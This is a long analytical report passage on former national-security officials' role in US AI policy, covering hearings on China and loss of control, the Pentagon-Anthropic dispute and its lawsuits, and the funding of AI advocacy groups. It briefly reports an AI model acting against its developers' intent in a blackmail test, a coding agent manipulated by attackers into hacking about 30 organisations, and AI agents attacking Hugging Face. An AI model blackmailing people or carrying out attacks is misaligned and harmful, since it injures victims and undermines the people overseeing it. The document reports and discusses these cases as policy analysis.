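The four members who asked about loss of control were evenly split between the parties. That is encouraging for anyone who wants it to be a bipartisan concern, although there were only four of them and all four also asked about competition or China. Moran asked which line the Chinese must not cross, and Beall answered by describing a kind of AI system, regardless of who built it. Moran agreed, and then said that America had to win the race.

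Other members treated the second race as part of the first. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said superintelligence would make its first owner the superpower of the century. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, told Beall that Beall had warned of a global crisis "if we lose this race", and concluded that America had to win. Within the previous hour or so, Beall had actually said that a crisis could follow if any nation built superintelligence.

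The transcript also shows little sign that Beall's former post made members take the danger more seriously. Krishnamoorthi had prepared his film clip before any witness spoke. Dunn asked about something he had read in Clark's newsletter, and the experiments that troubled both men came from Anthropic. Only Tokuda credited Beall, saying that his testimony made clear how large a threat superintelligence is. The Republicans' concern in this hearing came at least as much from Anthropic's published tests as from Beall.

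The five-minute limit on each member's questions also cut short discussion of superintelligence and control. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Beall what an international agreement on AI should cover. Beall began with nuclear stability and autonomous weapons, and Moulton's time ran out when Beall reached superintelligence. Tokuda asked about institutional budgets and energy first, so she had to request a written answer to her question about control.

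Close observers were still pleased. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described members as showing an awareness that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the AI blogger thezvi praised several of the questions but noted that most of the talk was about beating China.

### Later witnesses put chips first

Tarun Chhabra, a former technology coordinator at Biden's National Security Council, testified to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on 2 December 2025. By then he was Anthropic's head of national security. In Chhabra (2025), *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he asked senators to remember above all that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them is the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap with the United States in AI. He urged the government not to sell China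 chips like the H200. Trump approved H200 sales to China the same month.

Three of Chhabra's four recommendations were about closing off chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access. Misalignment came up only in the fourth, which called for America and its allies to develop voluntary standards for trustworthy AI. He said that leading Chinese labs do not usually publish details of any tests for misalignment, and he wanted developers to test their models before release and publish the results. Those are good safety practices in any country, but he listed misaligned behaviour among the risks of Chinese models and expected the standards to make allied countries prefer American models.

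He did not mention the blackmail test of his own company's model, which Clark had described to the House in June. Clark also linked the test to China, telling members that America could manage such behaviour at home but not in China. Still, Clark said plainly that AI systems can do things their creators did not intend, and that Anthropic's own model had done so. Of Anthropic's two witnesses, the one with the national-security career said less about misalignment, though a comparison of two witnesses is weak evidence and their hearings had different titles.

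Chhabra gave more attention to misuse. He described a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Anthropic's coding tool into attacking about 30 organisations. The AI system carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in only for the main decisions. The system was doing what the attackers wanted, though the amount it did unsupervised might also raise questions about control. Chhabra used the case to argue for better AI for defence.

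Matt Pottinger testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 January 2026, a month after the H200 decision. He asked members to imagine selling China the propulsion systems of American nuclear submarines, or helping its biological warfare programme. He said licensing the H200 was a step towards all such outcomes because the chips would speed up Chinese work on nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and drones, among other things.

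Pottinger then mostly rebutted three "myths", according to FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). He disputed that China's chip industry is close behind, citing Chinese AI developers who admit they are seriously short of computing power. He answered the "addiction" argument for chip sales much as Cass had, and added that China's leaders were spending tens of billions of dollars on their own chips. Finally, he rejected the claim that America had already lost. He asked Congress to reverse the H200 policy, leave China to develop its own technology at its own expense, and press allies to tighten their controls.

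In his statement, Pottinger presents AI as dangerous because of what a hostile government could do with it. He assumes that the government would stay in charge of the AI, and he does not mention loss of control.

Pottinger made more use of his former post than Beall did, and he used it to argue against selling chips. He credited Trump's first term with starting the export controls, compared the present moment to Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" missile-defence plan, and suggested that members contact Trump directly. He said that in his experience Trump always welcomed different views offered in good faith. A former Biden official could hardly have said that, and it is one of the clearest cases of a witness using past service to reach conservatives.

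David Feith gave the most detailed testimony, to the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June 2026. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told senators that he would focus on competition with China. In a passage on "personalized" power, he also said that AI lets armies find and strike individuals, and lets governments track and coerce them more closely than the tyrants of the last century could. But the question he raised was whether constitutional or authoritarian governments would hold that power.

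Much of Feith's statement lists weaknesses in the export controls. Independent analysts' median estimate was that China had obtained smuggled chips equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s through 2025, roughly a third of its total computing power. The range was 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the true number is very uncertain. Feith also described an apparent gap in American rules that had let Chinese firms' subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore buy servers full of Nvidia's newest chips. His experience of government is most useful here, because the gap had opened when one administration folded its older chip rules into a new rule and the next administration stopped enforcing the new rule.

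Feith called Anthropic's Mythos model a warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks and said he expected similar warnings in biology. He said this was a reason to keep powerful technology from adversaries, and argued that export controls are consistent with light regulation at home. His message probably appealed to senators of both parties. At a hearing the same day, lawmakers showed bipartisan support for keeping America's lead, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*.

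In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). The main danger they described was again that China would gain, this time through espionage.

### Counting what Beall and Feith asked for

The table sorts Beall's and Feith's recommendations by the danger they address, which makes the difference between the two men easier to see. It uses only their written testimony, which both could prepare without interruption. It counts each recommended government action once, under the danger the witness gave as the main reason for it.

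| Danger | Beall, June 2025 | Feith, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by adversaries | 1: keep American technology from China's military | 1: protect data centres from tampering through Chinese hardware |
| Falling behind China | 3: deregulate and build faster; get AI to soldiers and intelligence officers; deploy American AI abroad | 7: pass six bills on chips, chipmaking equipment, cloud access and model theft; oversee the Commerce Department's enforcement |
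| Military use without adequate human judgement | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 2: open talks with China on superintelligence; seek a verifiable treaty if possible | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 8 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Beall's first recommendation could go under falling behind China, since the technology he wanted to protect is also America's lead. Feith's request about data centres fits only loosely under misuse, because it concerns sabotage of transformers and servers rather than attacks using AI. Beall's proposed talks with China would cover superintelligence in hostile hands as well as superintelligence that nobody controls. Counting Beall's three verbs instead of his separate requests would give one in three for loss of control, the same share as two in six. No reasonable sorting would put any of Feith's requests under loss of control.

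Beall's column is perhaps the more surprising, because he is among the former officials most worried about superintelligence, yet four of his six requests were about China or adversaries. He may believe in both races. He may also have judged that a committee on China would listen to him about the second only if he was plainly serious about the first. If the classified testing programme in his spoken statement counts under loss of control and not misuse, the share for loss of control rises slightly, to three in seven.

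None of the eight requests in Feith's statement would directly reduce the chance that an American company loses control of its own system. Tighter export controls might help indirectly, if a larger lead made American developers feel able to slow down, but Feith did not make that argument.

### How committees shape testimony

A committee's chairman usually chooses the subject of a hearing and most of the witnesses, while the minority party can normally invite someone too. For example, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) notice for the January hearing lists Pottinger and Oren Cass, who had both signed the H20 letter. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats (2026) also list Jon Finer, Biden's principal deputy national security adviser, which suggests that they invited him. Finer, who said in *Written Statement of Jon Finer* (2026) that he was appearing in a personal capacity, gave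 the panel some partisan balance. But the committee had already put the danger from China first by titling the hearing "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party".

Witnesses who want results also talk about things the committee has the legal power to change. House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking both handle export controls. Feith went one by one through the bills that senators could pass. A week after Pottinger spoke, House Foreign Affairs approved the AI Overwatch Act, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026). The bill must already have been under way to advance that quickly, but Pottinger was at least speaking to people who could vote on it. A witness who came to discuss misalignment would have had no bill to point to.

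A hearing's remit only partly explains what witnesses say about AI. Beall and Mahnken, both former Pentagon officials, testified at the same hearing. Mahnken worried that America might "take counsel of our fears" and let China overtake it, and agreed with Johnson that too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down. His most distinctive concern was that Chinese commanders would trust AI to find the perfect battle plan and start a war on its advice. He raised this danger of poor human judgement only about China's army. Beall had about as much time and used it to warn about superintelligence, so a willing witness can raise loss of control even in a hearing about China.

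Congress has also heard about loss of control from people who never worked in national security. On 30 September 2026, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee led by Missouri Republican Josh Hawley held a hearing on "rogue" AI after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, testified that companies are trying to automate AI research itself. He gave them about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028 and warned that people would then depend on AI systems to explain what was happening (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

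Hawley thought the issue was worth a hearing without a former military official having to persuade him. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that he asked why developers should not pay for the damage their systems cause. China came up at this hearing too, and senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give it the lead. The hearing took place two months after a real incident. Chhabra, Pottinger and Feith testified before that incident, which may explain some of the difference between their testimony and Kokotajlo's.

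Another Republican had already raised the subject that year at a gathering where Beall was one of the experts. Eli Crane of Arizona, a former Navy SEAL with combat experience, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction" as it raced ahead, according to an article published by Rep. Min's office.

The closest Congress has come to Beall's proposal for talks was a hearing on 23 September 2026, which examined a binding and verifiable agreement between the United States and China on catastrophic AI risks. *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (IANS, 2026) names no witnesses, so it is unclear whether any former official took part. After the hearing, Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the China committee, wrote to three Chinese AI companies and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. He asked the companies whether they could shut down an advanced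 system that escaped control, and whether they would accept independent inspections. He asked Clayton for two formal assessments, one of how well America could respond to a loss of control and one of how well Xi understands the risks.

Khanna told the companies that "neither the US nor China wins" if people lose control of AI. Beall had written something very close to this for a hearing of the same committee fifteen months earlier, where Khanna asked about testing standards and unemployment among young graduates.

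## What happened when retired officers backed Anthropic against the Pentagon?

In March 2026, eight retired generals and admirals signed a letter to Congress about a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Only one retired general or admiral, Montgomery, had signed the H20 letter, and he signed this one too. The chip letters had also opposed Trump's policy, but some leading Republicans in Congress already agreed with them. This time the former officials opposed the department many of them had served and sided with a company that Trump and Hegseth had publicly attacked.

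### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks a target without a person deciding. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two because it did not believe Claude was safe for either purpose, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

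On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the label would mean Claude was too risky for the Pentagon to use, while using the Act would mean the Pentagon couldn't do without it.

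Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth ordered the designation, which no American company had received before, and told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

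### The letter to the Armed Services committees

On 5 March, 35 people wrote to the leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services committees. Sixteen were former officials, judging by the titles beside their names. They included Michael Hayden, a retired Air Force general and former CIA director; Donald Arthur, a retired vice admiral; and three former secretaries of the Navy or Air Force. Most of the others came from think tanks, civil-liberties groups and business, and one was the president of a teachers' union.

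In the text that the Foundation for American Innovation published, their main argument was legal. They wrote that supply-chain designations exist to keep out companies that answer to Beijing or Moscow, so using one on an American firm for keeping its safeguards was a "category error". They also thought that coercing a company this way raised serious First Amendment problems.

The signers also said the precedent would show any American company that sells to the government that it could face ruin for disagreeing about the safety of its own product. On national security, they said that America is in an AI race it must not lose, and that blacklisting a leading developer weakens the country's position. They therefore made their national-security case in terms of competition, even while defending limits on military AI.

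They asked Congress to pass laws governing AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Washington Technology's *Private sector, former military leaders urge Congress intervene in Pentagon-Anthropic dispute* (2026) reported that they also wanted Congress to examine the designation and consider reserving such labels for foreign threats. Carson, who signed, returned to the first request in his June letter on autonomous weapons.

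Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company had never challenged that right. The two sides disagreed over whether a company that turns down the Pentagon's terms should lose only the contract or much of its other business too.

### The former officials go to court

Because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in a federal district court in San Francisco and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The next day, 22 former service secretaries and retired senior officers asked the San Francisco court to accept an amicus brief. According to Newsday, they included Hayden and Thad Allen, the retired Coast Guard admiral who led the government's response to Hurricane Katrina.

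The retired officers accused Hegseth of using national-security powers for "retribution" against a company that had displeased him. They also argued that government actions without a legal basis weaken a military built on the rule of law, and that calling an American company a security risk was "extraordinary and unprecedented", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon*.

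Their other argument was about military readiness. Claude was part of many military systems, and they warned that sudden uncertainty about it could disrupt planning and put soldiers at risk during operations. They did not mention the war in Iran, which had just begun, but that week the admiral commanding American forces there confirmed that those forces were using "advanced AI tools", without saying which ones. Until recently, Anthropic had been the only company of its kind approved to work on classified military networks. Because of the dispute, military officials were looking to move that work to its competitors.

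The signers' experience counts most on this point. Hayden does not need to know how a language model works to judge what happens when an armed force abruptly loses a tool it depends on. But the argument does not depend on whether Anthropic's limits were wise, and the Pentagon could address much of it by removing Claude slowly.

Former officials filed three briefs in the D.C. Circuit. In one, the former service secretaries added that the designation would damage public confidence that the military obeys the law, according to MLex's *Former US military secretaries say designating Anthropic risk weakens military* (2026). The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the April version of that brief under the secretaries alone, but the court's opinion also credits the retired officers, so it is unclear whether all the officers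 stayed on the brief.

Former senior national-security officials made a more purely legal case in another brief. They called the designation a pretext for punishment and said Hegseth had not met the law's conditions or followed its procedures. They also invoked the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are punishments imposed without a trial. Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026) names some of the signers, including John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser under George W. Bush. Leon Panetta, a defence secretary and CIA director under Obama, and the Institute for Security and Technology filed the third brief together.

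The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 briefs for Anthropic and one for the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. No group of former officers filed for the Pentagon, but retired officers were not unanimous, and conservatives could find a general on either side. Dees published his Fortune article the same month, objecting to a private company setting limits on how the military uses AI.

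### Did anyone mention misalignment?

The letter does not mention misalignment or loss of control, and neither do the passages of the briefs that appeared in news coverage. The former officials instead raised the danger of the military using AI without adequate human judgement. They also opposed mass surveillance of Americans, which is a danger from the government and does not fit any of the four kinds.

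Employees of OpenAI and Google made the technical case in a separate brief. They said that the best current AI systems cannot safely or reliably handle lethal targeting alone, according to Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* (2026). Even this argument was about reliability rather than misalignment.

In ruling for the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, and that restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. In his view, this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as it needed.

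The Pentagon saw Claude as a system that might not do what its user intended, although it was behaving as its developer intended. Calling this misalignment would stretch the term, since Anthropic could have changed the restrictions at any time. The dispute was about who should control a military AI system, and nobody involved claimed that humans had lost control of one.

### Two courts, two answers

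| | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon relied on | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the measures temporarily, 26 March | Refused to pause the exclusion, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |
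| Latest state | Case in the Ninth Circuit appeals court still open in October | Request for a rehearing undecided on 20 November |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment, Anthropic's right to due process and federal administrative law. She called the government's evidence "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She wrote that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026).

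That is close to what the 22 former officials had told Lin in March. But Anthropic had made the same argument itself, so the ruling does not show that the officials' support made a difference.

Katsas found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude. He also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. The two laws may explain part of the difference. The defence procurement law covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 Act covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The former officials' point about Beijing and Moscow is therefore stronger under the procurement law.

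The former officers had argued that the war made it dangerous to cut off Claude suddenly, but the D.C. judges saw the war as a reason for courts not to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI. When they refused to pause the exclusion in April, they thought this concern outweighed the financial harm to one company.

For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling prevents it from telling contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Its lawyers argue that the panel's decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). This argument is a stronger version of the March letter's warning about precedent. Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because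 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### How the administration and Republicans responded

The administration does not seem to have answered the former officials directly. The Pentagon declined to comment on the March briefs because the case was in court, and kept defending the designation there. This was milder than its treatment of Kelly, whose punishment a judge had blocked the month before the letter.

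The clearest remarks by Republican senators came a week before the letter. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican on the Armed Services Committee, called the public fight "sophomoric". Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026) reports that he said Congress should weigh in on a tool that could enable mass surveillance. Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the committee, expected the two sides to settle and said there were "other sources" if Anthropic would not go along.

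So Tillis had objected without prompting from a retired admiral. Wicker was one of the four people the former officials wrote to, but none of his known statements shows that they changed his mind. Democrats were more critical from the start. Kelly accused the Pentagon of trying to "strong-arm" Anthropic. Later in March, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and five colleagues wrote to six AI companies to ask about their dealings with the Pentagon (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies' Engagements*, 2026).

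Reactions on the right outside Congress were mixed. On the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) presented the September ruling as confirming Hegseth's central point, that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with operations. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, joined free-speech groups in a brief for Anthropic on 9 March. That was a day before the retired officers went to court, so Cato was not following their lead.

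### Where Republican voters started

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, commissioned a poll of 1,976 American adults on 25 February 2026. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) reports that among Republicans who knew about the dispute, 44% said penalising Anthropic was necessary for national security, 39% called it government overreach and 16% were unsure. Among Democrats who knew about it, 57% called it overreach.

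The Republican figures are less precise than they look. Only 44% of all respondents had heard more than "not much" about the dispute. If about a third of the sample was Republican, and Republicans were as well informed as other respondents, there would be around 290 informed Republicans and a margin of error of about six percentage points on each figure. The five-point gap could easily be chance, so it is safest to say that informed Republicans were divided.

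They were much less divided about the limits themselves. Among all Republicans, 81% said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force, the same share as among Democrats. In another question, 65% of Republicans agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products even if the government objects. Yet 54% of Republicans also supported using emergency laws to make an AI company comply, compared with 28% of Democrats. Most Republicans already agree with a retired general who argues for human control of weapons. It is harder to persuade them that a company may insist on that control when a Republican defence secretary objects.

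Morning Consult ran the poll two days before Hegseth ordered the designation, eight days before the letter and almost two weeks before the first brief from retired officers. It therefore gives a baseline but cannot show whether the former officials changed opinion. A later poll with the same questions would show any change, but the war and the court rulings could also have caused it.

Even a clear fall in Republican support for Anthropic would be hard to interpret because of who signed the letter. All three former service secretaries who signed had served Bill Clinton or Joe Biden, and Hayden had criticised Trump for years. Republicans might discount them as political opponents, whatever they think of retired officers in general. Pottinger and Feith, who had served in Trump's first administration and signed the chip letters, did not sign this one. If they had, the letter would have been a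 better test of whether former officials whom conservatives trust can oppose a Republican administration and keep that trust.

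## Who organises and pays for this advocacy?

In the press release for the H20 letter, MacKenzie counts Carson among the former officials and then quotes him as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which published it. A careful reader can see both roles, but the 20 "experts and former officials" in the first line include the organiser. Groups like ARI choose whom to approach and usually help decide what to request, so their aims and funding matter.

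### Four groups and their donors

Carson and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023. In *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, ARI says it wants rules that protect the public while allowing innovation. One of its ten principles is maintaining America's lead, so it has its own reasons to campaign about chips. It takes no money from for-profit corporations or outside the United States. Its named donors include Omidyar Network, Coefficient Giving and Carson himself, but it does not say how much each gave.

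Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $3 million over two years to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), according to its *Americans for Responsible Innovation general support*. The grant came from its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, although ARI also campaigns on chips and autonomous weapons.

Beall's AI Policy Network is much smaller and has a narrower aim. In *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, Starr, who runs the group's operations and fundraising, told potential donors that much of its work is about reducing the risk that people lose control of AI. Starr wrote that within a year the group had held more than two dozen private events with members of Congress, typically dinners, split about evenly between the parties. They lasted one to three hours, far longer than any exchange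 at a hearing. Beall may therefore tell Congress more in private than in his testimony.

The network needed $1.17 million for its lobbying arm in 2025. At the time of the appeal, it had received $629,000 over twelve months and pledges of another $125,000, all from individuals whom Starr did not name. It also pays outside lobbyists, and its filings show $130,000 in lobbying through one firm, according to congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc*. A sister organisation, the AI Policy Institute, runs opinion polls and has a base budget of $3.87 million for 2026, according to Manifund's *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education*.

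The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Superintelligence Statement, spent $46.2 million in 2025, about forty times what the AI Policy Network needed. It spent more than half of that on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* names Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, as its largest donor "by far". He gave it $665.8 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. The institute refuses money from governments, large technology companies and AI developers.

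One donor provided 99% of the Future of Life Institute's revenue in 2025, according to its *Financial Statements*. The donor was almost certainly the Lightcone Foundation, a related charity that gave $45.2 million and has the institute's executive director on its board. The institute says part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, so Lightcone probably holds some of that money, though the accounts do not show where it went.

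Buterin no longer seems to like how the institute uses his gift. He has said he is no longer closely aligned with it because it moved from a broad agenda on existential risks towards cultural and political advocacy about AI, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*. His gift was unconditional, so the institute has continued this advocacy despite his objections. That makes it hard to call the Superintelligence Statement a front for the institute's main donor. It also means that a board of five people controls a very large sum without having to keep any donor happy.

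The Institute for Security and Technology, which surveyed national-security professionals with support from the Future of Life Institute, has the broadest agenda of the four. It works on ransomware and nuclear crises as well as AI, and tries to bring technologists and policymakers together. In July 2025 it ran a crisis exercise for AI company leaders and former senior officials. According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the industry participants kept looking to the officials to use powerful AI tools decisively, while the officials said the tools were unfamiliar and that industry had the expertise. Another exercise that year was about a possible loss of control at an AI company.

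The Institute for Security and Technology also has the most varied donors. In 2025 they included the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving, as well as Microsoft, Meta, Amazon's cloud business, the German and Swiss foreign ministries and some anonymous donors. Three foundations with no special focus on AI safety supplied about $8 million of the $8.9 million in grants recorded in tax filings for 2020 to 2024, according to Grantable's *Institute for Security and Technology*. Those filings do not cover 2025, so they do not show how much the institute's AI safety donors now give.

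These groups have ties to one another. Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute both support the Institute for Security and Technology, and Coefficient Giving also supports ARI. Beall has a profile on the Institute for Security and Technology's website. Agreement between two of these groups about AI is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between organisations with separate donors and staff.

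### Former officials at AI companies

AI companies also recruit former officials, and can offer them jobs and board seats.

| Former official | Government career | Role at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA until 2024 | Joined OpenAI's board in June 2024 |
| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army until September 2026 | OpenAI's senior counselor for national security modernization, announced in November 2026 |
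| Tarun Chhabra | Technology coordinator at the National Security Council, 2021 to 2025 | Anthropic's head of national security policy |
| Richard Fontaine | National Security Council, State Department and Defense Policy Board | Trustee of the trust that selects members of Anthropic's board |
| Patrick Shanahan | Acting Secretary of Defense | Member of Anthropic's national-security advisory council from August 2025 |

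Driscoll's case is the most recent. As Army Secretary he pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software, and two months after leaving he joined OpenAI, which sells it. *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, as saying that OpenAI was hiring significant officials to strengthen its relationship and its business with government agencies. Driscoll said he wanted to help the United States and its allies use the technology responsibly, and the two explanations could both be true.

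When OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, to its board, it emphasised his knowledge of cybersecurity and gave him a seat on the board's Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2024). He is well qualified to judge whether a company can keep spies away from its models. But as a board member he also has a duty to the company, so listeners should know about the post when he speaks in public about AI.

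The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026) listed Chhabra's Anthropic post in February 2026. He had testified about chips under that title, so senators knew who employed him. Anthropic stands to gain if export controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and it now pays Chhabra to argue for them. However, he already believed in export controls before Anthropic hired him. He had led the development of American export-control policy while in government, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*.

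In August 2025 Anthropic set up an advisory council of eleven former senators and senior officials. Anthropic (2025) said the council would help the United States and its allies keep "enduring technological advantages" and find useful applications of AI for security. CDO Magazine (2025) lists among its members the former senators Roy Blunt, a Republican, and Jon Tester, a Democrat, and Patrick Shanahan (not the retired general Jack Shanahan).

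The left-wing magazine Jacobin objects to such ties. Its article *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) points out that four trustees elect most of Anthropic's board and that one of them runs a leading national-security think tank, which it says casts doubt on the company's stated mission of benefiting humanity. Yet Anthropic's connections did not protect it much, since Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation six months after the company announced the council.

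Some links do not involve employment. In January 2025, Pottinger and Amodei co-wrote an article that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies lists among its publications. Six months later, Pottinger signed the H20 letter. Co-writing the article shows that the two men agreed about something, but it is not evidence that Anthropic paid Pottinger.

### How many officers join the defence industry?

Hartung and Fisher (2023), in *March of the Four-Stars*, traced 32 four-star generals and admirals who retired between June 2018 and July 2023, and found that at least 26 went to work in the arms industry. Fifteen advised small or medium-sized contractors or sat on their boards. Five went to lobbying firms with clients in the industry. Hartung and Fisher work for the Quincy Institute, which is critical of the arms industry, and they define the industry broadly enough to include financial firms that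 invest in weapons.

Other counts include lower ranks and civilians. The congressional watchdog GAO found that 14 large contractors had hired about 1,700 recent former officials, among them generals, admirals and people who had managed the department's purchases. A report by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) counted 672 cases at the 20 largest contractors as of 2021, and in 91% of them the person had become a registered lobbyist. But that total includes former members of Congress and their staff. Going by Hartung and Fisher's numbers, a retired four-star officer is more likely to sit on a board than to lobby.

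These figures are only a base rate and don't show whether a particular signer has a paid position. Mullen, for example, retired about seven years before the period that Hartung and Fisher studied. There seems to be no similar count for chipmakers or AI companies, though one would be more useful here.

Defenders of the practice say that retired officers help contractors make equipment that suits the people who use it. Hartung and Fisher reply that contractors could get such advice without hiring so many officers. They also describe how James Mattis, a Marine general, pressed the Army to use blood tests made by Theranos, then joined the company's board for $150,000 a year and defended its practices. The tests did not work, and Mattis later said that nobody had told him about their limitations while he served on the board. He may have been sincere, but the case should worry anyone who relies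 on a general's opinion of a new technology.

Commercial ties probably favour some warnings about AI over others. A contractor that sells drones or software can make money if Congress fears falling behind China, but hardly any company would make money from a ban on superintelligence. Industry money is therefore a better reason to distrust a retired officer's call for faster military AI than to distrust Mullen's signature. When people warn about loss of control, the influence of nonprofit donors needs checking instead.

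### Are they fronts for someone else's cause?

David Sacks, the White House adviser who defended the H20 sales, has complained about "propaganda money" in the AI debate. According to Fortune (2025), this money comes largely from effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Some of its members prioritise preventing catastrophes such as AI that nobody controls. Sacks was complaining about AI safety advocacy in general, but his complaint also applies to ARI and the Institute for Security and Technology because Coefficient Giving supports both.

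Conservative journalists have made a more partisan version of the charge. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* connected the Secure AI Project, which promotes state AI laws, to Open Philanthropy and its funder Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and major Democratic donor. A spokesman replied that the project supports legislators from both parties and that the public overwhelmingly wants guardrails. The article gives conservatives who respect generals a reason to distrust a letter from former officials if ARI organised it.

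The Bitcoin Policy Institute alleges that foreign actors use state media, nonprofit networks and anonymous money to turn Americans against AI. For example, it accuses Chinese and Russian state media of campaigning against American export controls. That example fits the former officials badly, because Pottinger, Feith and Carson want to tighten those controls.

Critics have a stronger point about secrecy. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reported that Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to political committees. Public First Action lists transparency as its top AI policy issue, but its only publicly disclosed donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million on condition that the money did not go towards influencing federal elections. ARI and the AI Policy Network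 have the same legal form, which lets them keep donors' names private, though ARI publishes some.

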